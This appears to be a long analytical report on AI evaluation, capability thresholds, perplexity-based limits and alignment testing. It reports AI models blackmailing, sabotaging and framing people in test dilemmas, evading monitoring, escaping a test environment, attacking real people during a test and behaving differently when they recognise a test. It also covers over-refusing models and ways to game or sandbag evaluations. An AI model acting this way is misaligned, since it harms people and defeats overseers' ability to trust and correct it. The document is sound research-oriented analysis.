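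A high score on a capability test costs the developer money, so the developer is tempted to choose the version of the test most likely to give a low score. Suppose a model's ability is exactly at the threshold and the test has a random error that is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. One test will flag the model half the time. If the developer could defend any of four set-ups, with independent errors, and reports the lowest score, the model will be flagged only when all four scores exceed the threshold, which happens 6 percent of the time. If the developer reports the highest score, the model will be flagged 94 percent of the time. For a model one standard deviation above the threshold, one test would flag it 84 percent of the time, but the lowest of four scores would miss it half the time. Companies that enter many private versions in a public ranking select scores in the same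 way, but they choose the highest.

There is little direct evidence that developers test less rigorously to stay under a threshold. Such evidence would be hard to find, because a company's report describes only the tests it ran. Some evidence suggests the opposite, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers that added safeguards when they could not rule out a danger, which is a cautious response to uncertain test results.

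Outsiders can seldom check developers' claims about their systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an unusually close inspection of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. That is a reasonable commercial concern, but without the evidence readers cannot judge whether the conclusions follow.

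A developer can also change its framework. In early versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but it dropped the promise in version 3, adopted in February 2026. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The strictness of both companies' promises therefore depends partly on their competitors, which is a strong argument for limits that apply to all developers.

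### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos

The clearest test of what a threshold does came on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and that it was releasing the model that day. A model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

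OpenAI responded by isolating the model more strictly inside the company, encrypting saved copies and monitoring everything the model did there, including its written reasoning. The model had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. For customers, OpenAI made the model harder to trick into harmful answers and trained it to refuse more requests from users the company had flagged as a possible risk. OpenAI also began monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever the model used tools for a customer, at what the company called "significant compute cost".

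The threshold therefore made Astra harder to release, but did not prevent the release or keep the model out of general use. It also didn't lead OpenAI to build a model with less skill at hacking, because the framework required only that the safeguards be sufficient for the ability. OpenAI reported that Astra resisted misuse better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

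Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argued that OpenAI should not have launched Astra, mainly because the safeguards rely heavily on reading the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI itself said had become a less reliable guide to its behaviour. In OpenAI's tests, the model could sometimes evade monitoring when told to. At the launch Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, promised to "withhold scaling" if the company's ability to monitor its models fell below a certain level. OpenAI had published a threshold for the dangerous ability that monitoring was supposed to contain, but Transformer pointed out that nobody outside the company knows the level set for monitoring itself.

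In April 2026, by contrast, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. According to the model's system card, Anthropic's framework did not require this restriction. Another company had sold a model widely after giving it the highest danger rating it had. The models and dates differ, and safeguards may have improved in the months between. Still, these cases suggest that a company's own judgement, and what it hopes to sell, affect access at least as much as the rating does.

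Cyber ability is awkward to set a threshold for because customers want it. A model that can find software flaws for attackers can also find them for the software's owners. In a policy essay, OpenAI cites its president, Greg Brockman, on a "defenders window", a limited period in which frontier AI can help defenders. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in the same announcement that introduced it as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. Developers have little commercial reason to avoid an ability they can advertise, so the frameworks have mainly changed who may use a model's hacking skill and under what supervision.

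### Training an ability out

Few paying customers need knowledge of biological weapons, so a threshold for this capability is the most likely to change what developers build.

The simplest way to prevent a model from learning such knowledge is to keep it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text. That was more than ten times the resistance of earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering protects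 less well once a model can search the internet.

An Anthropic study from the same year, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, found a smaller effect. The team used an automatic classifier to remove harmful documents and trained new models on the rest. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so filtering removed a third of the margin above chance. Scores on harmless subjects stayed about the same.

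Both studies measured the result largely with test questions, but a model that fails questions about dangerous facts may still be able to work some of them out. Models of this size can't do much of that, but far larger ones may. The experiments show that developers can remove knowledge, but not whether they can remove a capability from a model that reasons well.

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the open models it released in August 2025, reports that the company filtered hazardous biology text out of the training data with tools it had already used for GPT-4o. This is evidence that concern about a named danger can change what a model learns. It does not show that the capability threshold led to the filtering, because OpenAI might have done the same to avoid bad publicity. In the cases here, developers have usually let models gain a dangerous ability and then controlled access to it, instead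 of filtering the training data.

### Tests that look for the most a model can do

Defenders of safety frameworks have a good reply to the charge that the frameworks encourage test-taking. Safety testers try to find out the most a model could do in the wrong hands, whereas a buyer wants to know how it usually performs. The testers therefore give the model good tools, many attempts and sometimes extra training. Until they have tried hard to raise a low score, it is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested.

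Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, since anyone who downloads an open model can train it further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this training, which used reinforcement learning and, for the biology tasks, web browsing. The resulting model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below High in both areas. This result is more convincing than an ordinary low score because the team was trying to produce a high one.

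Dangerous-capability tests also give a developer an unusual reason to look for leaked answers. On a public benchmark, leaked answers raise a model's score, which helps its developer. On a dangerous-capability test, they make the model look more dangerous than it is, and the developer has to deal with the false alarm. The developer has no such reason to look for faults that make a dangerous model appear safe, such as a broken grader that rejects a working attack. Faults that overstate a model's ability and faults that understate it are both common in public coding tests, and nothing suggests that private tests are free of them.

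The reply is therefore right about the purpose of these tests, but how well they work depends on who runs them and how much effort that person makes. Open Philanthropy warned that evaluations were not on track to fill the role that if-then commitments give them. A model's maximum capability has since become harder to establish. METR finds that recent models increasingly recognise when a test concerns their alignment, and a model that recognises a test may perform below its full ability.

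Some failures also appear only in use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that could work on a task for a long time. When OpenAI gave some of its staff access, the model behaved badly in ways that none of the pre-release tests had covered. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored access for a limited group.

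### A shared limit on prediction

By autumn 2026, some developers no longer thought separate frameworks were enough. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. On 30 November, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman proposed that labs agree on common limits. Their post, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

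Under the proposal's two principles, the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and a lab could pass each threshold only after showing that it had enough safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't give a level for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. Altman and Brockman argue that rules have to be shared so that cautious labs don't fall behind. They add that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

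The yardstick they prefer is perplexity, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had put forward a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A base model, meaning one that has only been through pretraining, reads a passage and at each point gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the tokens that really came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its perplexity on that passage is

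exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability of the right token. If a model gives the right token a probability of 1/4 every time, the average is 1.386 and the perplexity is 4, which is the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely options. If it gives a probability of 1/2 half the time and 1/8 the other half, the average is again 1.386 and the perplexity 4. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. OpenAI reports the average itself, known as log-perplexity or pretraining loss, and lower is better.

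Pachocki defends this measure by arguing that most AI techniques merely harness an ability that models gain in pretraining, when they learn to predict a very large body of text. If so, a measure of prediction tracks the source of a model's abilities instead of the tasks that somebody chose to test. The measure also has an attraction for critics of benchmarks, because predicting unfamiliar text draws on many kinds of knowledge at once, which would make it harder for a developer to teach a model just what the test requires.

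### OpenAI's record and how to read it

Pachocki published results for 13 models on OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. The left-hand figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other figures follow from these if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. The last column gives the typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the correct token.

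| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model behind the first major mathematics results | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% |

The scale is hard to interpret because differences that look small correspond to large changes in what models can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which values. The scale also has no reference point for human ability, although the proposed limits are supposed to be relative to people.

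Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. To get from a log-perplexity of 0.76 to the range where OpenAI expects the next large change, a developer would need about three years at the older rate but five or six months at the newer one. If the newer rate is real and lasts, developers would soon reach a limit set at that range. But that rate is based on less than a year of data and few models.

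The cause of the break is also unclear. A commentator on the forum LessWrong suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would produce a steep fall without any lasting change in the speed of research. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph may come from how OpenAI took the measurements. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, though OpenAI concedes that its held-out collection is small.

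Other measures did not speed up in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a hypothesis that three METR researchers put forward on 5 December. They suggest that models differ in how well they use extra output, so a break in the perplexity trend need not appear in indices of overall capability. If they are right, a limit on perplexity and a limit on capability would take effect at different times.

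### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, called loss an excellent research tool and offered to work on shared measures. He also described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

The most basic problem is that loss covers only pretraining and misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples, which refer to AECI, Anthropic's index of overall capability.

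| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the first three have nearly the same loss because OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, and for 18 months improved its models only through later training. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on Anthropic's capability index. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

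Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much models would still improve under a limit on pretraining. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so a limit that stopped all progress in pretraining would still have left about half of that rate, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent.

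Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models. A limit would also lead companies to move money from pretraining to other methods, which might then advance faster. But Pachocki's argument implies that reinforcement learning may work less well on a weaker base model, and Ivanov points out that halving the speed of progress could be worthwhile.

Kaplan also objects that a developer can shift the score by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. Two labs may also get different scores for equally good models because they divide text into tokens differently. If a passage has a total negative log probability of 1,000 and one model divides it into 1,000 tokens, its log-perplexity is 1. A model that predicts the passage equally well but divides it into 800 tokens scores 1.25. Dividing the total by the number of characters solves this problem, and Ivanov made a similar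 correction, but it is harder to deal with a developer that wants a bad score.

Ivanov's example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any Z in the test text, which would make its perplexity infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. A developer could also raise perplexity more subtly. Suppose 2 percent of the tokens in the test text are a particular punctuation mark, and the developer trains its base model to give them a thousandth of their proper probability. Log-perplexity would rise by 0.02 × ln 1,000, or about 0.14. A model at 0.76 would then score 0.90, close to GPT-4, and a little further training could restore what it had lost. An auditor who looked at the individual predictions would catch this particular trick, but would need access to the base model, which companies rarely give to anyone.

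The last objection is the most relevant to what incentives select. If labs may not improve prediction beyond a certain point, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers potentially more dangerous. Evidence that training against automatic graders can encourage cheating gives some support to that worry. A limit on perplexity would restrict pretraining, which rewards a model for predicting text of every kind, but not training that depends on graders. Because the industry already trains for tests, the limit could worsen the problem critics describe, that AI systems are optimised for evaluations rather than understanding.

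The size of that effect is uncertain. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* credits reinforcement learning with dramatic improvements in reasoning but describes the method as very inefficient. If reinforcement learning soon becomes too expensive to extend, labs under a limit would have less to gain by switching to it. Developers are also expanding it with no limit in place, so the effect of a limit should be compared with what they would have done anyway.

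### What each side would need to show

OpenAI would have to link a given level of perplexity to a danger. This is difficult because, as Mowshowitz points out, perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models became much more capable. OpenAI could publish the perplexity of many base models alongside the best results anyone has obtained from each after further training. If those results improve steeply as perplexity falls, and a given base model soon stops improving with further training, then limiting perplexity limits capability. If further training keeps getting more out of the same base models each year, as Ivanov found, the limit would have to tighten over time to have the same effect, but Altman and Brockman expect their limits to loosen.

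It would also need a version of the test that labs cannot choose for themselves. Each lab now measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the loss curves but not their levels, as oaoage notes. An independent body could keep a secret collection of new text, run every lab's base model on it and report the loss per character. The body would have to refresh the text regularly, and labs would have to let it inspect their models for deliberate damage.

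Kaplan's case also has gaps. His evidence that loss does not capture capability comes from an index built on benchmarks, and reinforcement learning is when developers can most directly train for benchmarks. Some of the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 may therefore reflect skill at tests, though probably not most of them, given how much better o3 was at hard problems. Anthropic could settle the matter by comparing models with equal loss on real work that no developer had prepared for. It could also test the claim about danger by giving copies of one base model different amounts of reinforcement learning and measuring how often each cheats or evades monitoring.

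Anthropic would then have to show that its preferred measures work better. It wants to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. These measures are closer to what people fear than a prediction score is, but they require more judgement and give a company more room to choose a flattering definition. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access like that of its own risk teams, which would help if the evaluators are allowed to publish their findings.

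Limits on computing power are the main alternative. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes capping the number of calculations in a training run and verifying the cap by tracking AI chips. Inspectors can count chips without trusting anyone's test, and the cap covers calculations at every stage of training. But better methods let a developer get more from the same number of calculations, and a METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz thinks such gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration. Perplexity reflects those gains when they come from pretraining, but not when they come from reinforcement learning. A lab facing limits on both computing power and perplexity would have fewer ways around them than a lab facing only one, though it could still improve its reinforcement learning methods without using more computing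 power.

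## When safety tests become training targets

Safety tests also cover conduct, such as whether a model lies, helps with crimes or resists shutdown. Developers want good results on these tests, and an obvious way to get them is to train the model on similar cases. But the model may then behave better only in such cases.

### Refusing to blackmail, and knowing why

In 2025 Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas where they could pursue a goal, or avoid shutdown, by doing something seriously wrong. Some models blackmailed an engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then looked for training that would stop its own models from doing this.

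The main comparison used Claude Sonnet 4, whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so its pretraining data could not have included anything about them. The team averaged the model's rate of misbehaviour across three tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

The team first had Claude write tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it did nothing wrong. It then tried transcripts in which the model also reasoned about its ethics and values. In another dataset, a user described an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice without having to act.

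| Extra training | Amount of text | Misconduct on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good conduct | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last two models did about equally well on the tests, but the model trained on advice did best on the overall measure of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a wider range of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered misconduct on that test without reducing it on the audit.

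This is the difference between passing a test and understanding its point. A person who understands why blackmail is wrong can both refrain from it and advise a friend against it. The model trained on advice applied what it had learned from conversation to its own actions, while much of what the other model learned applied only to one type of dilemma. However, the advice data differed from the dilemmas in both subject matter and task, so the experiment does not show which difference mattered more.

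The content of the advice clearly mattered. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the team left out this step, the misconduct rate was 19 percent, barely better than with no extra training. The audit is more convincing evidence than the three tests, because the team had used those test scores to compare many datasets and guide its choices.

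Training on a test also makes it less useful as a warning. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas of this kind, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that penalties from an imperfect monitor can also favour hidden misconduct over open misconduct, whereas removing the reward for cheating does not necessarily do so.

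### How far the lesson carried

Anthropic also tried teaching principles without example conversations. It trained a model on documents discussing the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems, written to resemble ordinary pretraining text. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories did not target blackmail. In a separate experiment with smaller models, the benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

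Other results suggest that the models had absorbed the principles only partly, since a model with a firm grasp of them would apply them whatever it was called. Before the new training, Sonnet 4 behaved much better in one of the sabotage dilemmas when the AI in the story was named "Claude" than when it had another name. Even Opus 4.5 answered somewhat differently when researchers asked what Claude believes than when they asked what it believes itself.

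Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating. They also say their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, who found only that some training carries over much further than the obvious kind. Lindsey's statement is a general judgement rather than a controlled comparison, but it comes from a company with strong reasons to want its character training to work.

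### Ten failures and what else the researchers checked

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for better training methods. Each team of five agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one of ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. The agents proposed training methods and tried them on small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The score for each failure came from three to five public benchmarks. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw their questions.

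For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these shares, which they set to zero if any benchmark failed to improve. In a side experiment, they gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads. The team's best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark and 2.0 percent on a second, but widened the gap on a third by 11.9 percent. An ordinary average of the three results would be about 20 percent, which would suggest overall progress, but the researchers' rule gives zero because the model got worse on the third benchmark.

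They found the same with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's refusals. Three teams each improved on their own benchmark, but on average their winning methods barely changed results on unseen tests. Relying on a single benchmark also favoured models that refuse too much. On one benchmark, methods that the researchers rejected for this fault had closed 80 percent of the gap, compared with 29 percent for those they accepted. Choosing by that score alone would have meant picking a model that turned away many harmless requests.

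With several benchmarks as the target, much more of the improvement carried over to other tests. For all ten failures, models trained with the top-scoring methods did better than the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. Some of these hidden benchmarks were more unfamiliar than others. The one for power seeking was a set of new games from a benchmark the agents had already worked on, while the one for prompt injection required the model to use tools, which it had not done in the other tests. The researchers also used Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents a scenario and talks to another to provoke bad behaviour. The methods reduced misconduct in this audit for almost every failure, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

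The audits suggest that moving from the middle of the agents' ranking to the top did little to improve safety. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winning method 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures and treat the pattern as an open question. It resembles the early part of the curve that Gao and colleagues measured, where true quality levels off while the proxy score keeps rising.

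The winning methods may also have made the models less capable. Each method had to pass a check on general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, but the check would usually detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop was within the margin of error, but ten drops in the same direction are hard to explain by chance.

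The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers worked on. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data that raised the alignment score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65 percent, close to the released model's 72 percent. This time the Petri audit was the target, so it could no longer serve as an independent check. The researchers did reject any method that made the model more likely to recognise a test, since that could improve the score without improving the model.

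All ten failures already had tests, and Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to problems where nobody can easily check the answer. Those include failures that nobody has noticed yet, which have no benchmark score to improve. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned system is safe, even if the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it.

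### Safety scores that followed general ability

A few years ago, critics had the more basic complaint that many safety benchmarks measured general ability under another name. Richard Ren and colleagues made this case in *Safetywashing* (2024). They statistically combined many language models' results on standard ability tests into one capability score per model, then calculated how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

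Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capabilities. These included tests of ethical knowledge and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scores on others, such as tests of bias and resistance to jailbreaks, did not. A company could therefore report progress on some safety benchmarks just by building a more capable model, which the researchers called safetywashing. They recommended that safety researchers concentrate on measures that don't improve simply because models become more capable.

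A safety benchmark that correlates closely with capability can still be useful, because a model that knows more may be safer in some respects. But rising scores on such a benchmark don't show whether safety work is having an effect, or whether it is keeping up with the dangers that greater capability brings.

Later tests have tried to separate a model's conduct from its ability. MASK, a 2025 benchmark that Ren also helped develop, tests what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else. More capable models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. Chen and colleagues used MASK as one of their targets and required general ability to stay roughly the same, so greater ability cannot explain their gains. Gray Swan found that leading models cheat at very different rates, which also suggests that conduct no longer simply follows ability.

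This answers the 2024 complaint for some tests, but it doesn't show whether any of them predicts how models behave in real use. Lotfi and colleagues say nobody has established that link. More capable models are also better at recognising tests, which could bring the old problem back.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, has become common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

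Suppose that one in ten models reaching a final safety test is unsound, meaning that it would misbehave in real use. Sound models always pass, and unsound ones pass 20 percent of the time when they don't suspect a test. If they never suspect one, a pass reduces the chance that a model is unsound from 10 percent to about 2 percent. But if unsound models suspect a test 96 percent of the time and always behave well when they do, they pass almost 97 percent of the time, and a pass reduces the chance only to 9.7 percent. A pass then provides almost no reassurance, although a failure would still prove that the model is unsound.

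This is the worst case. A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and may behave the same way regardless. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this consistency evaluation invariance, and Anthropic asks for it in Claude's constitution. If a model were completely invariant, even constant suspicion would not distort the test results.

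How far current models fall short is unclear. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity to judge whether treating the situation as a test had shaped a real choice. It found signs of this in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema finds the wording of these results confusing and complains that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changed, or whether it became better or worse.

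In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The team therefore advises testers to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when a model reasons that nothing is real.

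Good behaviour in a safety test deserves less trust if the model may have recognised the test, and reading its reasoning carefully does not fully solve this problem. *where we are on evaluation awareness* notes that Anthropic's Mythos has behaved as if it recognised a test without mentioning this in its written reasoning. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing such recognition. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

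Testers most need to know how much a model's behaviour depends on whether it believes it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues measured something similar by changing what o3 believed about its grader. Developers could also compare copies of a model that expect a test with copies that expect real work. If both behaved alike, a good result on a safety test would be much better evidence of how the model behaves in real work, however often it suspected it was being tested.

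## Tests meant to tell understanding from test skill

A model that answers familiar questions well may be unable to use the same knowledge elsewhere, and one that behaves well in familiar dilemmas may misbehave in new ones. Several research groups have designed experiments to detect these failures, and others have looked for signs of them in patterns in scores across many benchmarks.

### Defining a concept and using it

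Exams work for people because human misunderstandings are predictable. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that a model may misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would. It could then pass an exam that a person could pass only by understanding the concept. They call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme when asked to apply the scheme, and then recognised that its words did not rhyme.

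The team tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After a correct definition, the team asked the model to classify examples, write its own and edit others. The models failed 40 percent of the writing tasks and 40 percent of the editing tasks. They misclassified about 28 percent of the examples, which the team reports as 55 percent because its scale sets guessing at 100.

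A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the study has no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues judged that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they did not test any people. The post's writer still doubts that people would fail 20 to 30 percent of the time. That range comes from halving all three failure rates, but Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only the classification rate, so the models failed more often than the post suggests.

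The same researchers also checked whether models agreed with themselves. Each model produced an example of a concept and later judged whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32 percent of the time, and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 only about 2 percent. But this consistency did not carry over to another test, in which each model wrote follow-up questions to MMLU questions it had answered correctly, answered them and graded its answers. The grades conflicted with what the model had set out to write in 33 percent of cases for o3-mini, 25 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 23 percent for GPT-4o. All these models are now obsolete, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones.

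People are inconsistent too. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short questions about everyday events. Both correctly answered that soup on a stove gets warmer when somebody turns the stove on, but they often got the answer wrong when the soup was on a table. People averaged 71 percent, while GPT-5.2 scored 87 percent and DeepSeek-R1 90 percent. A second group of people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, and some defended them, so inattention does not explain the errors.

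An inconsistent answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks something people have. But the model whose errors best matched people's was a small one that scored only 61 percent, and the leading models' errors were less like people's. The questions also differed from those in the Potemkin study, so the results do not provide the baseline that study lacks.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

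Kepler could use the shape of a planet's orbit to predict where the planet would be. Newton's law of gravitation gave the same predictions and also applied to problems Kepler had never considered. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, would also get from predicting orbits to Newton's law. They trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly.

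Those predictions could not show what the model had learned, because an ellipse and a force law describe the same orbit. The team therefore tested how the model generalised from little data by fine-tuning copies of it on 100 small datasets, each containing a different quantity calculated from the planets' relative positions, velocities and masses. A model that represented orbits in those terms should make similar predictions for planets in similar states and different ones for planets in different states, but this model often did the reverse.

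The team also trained the model to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A program then searched for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a single mass and ignored distance altogether. A simple method that started from the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law every time, so the data were sufficient.

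Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such models instead learn about as much as their training task requires. Models trained on game records almost always proposed legal moves. When researchers trained them to reconstruct the board, they often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one.

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text included plenty of physics. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without identifying them as forces. Most of the models' estimates of the other values were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models have since been replaced.

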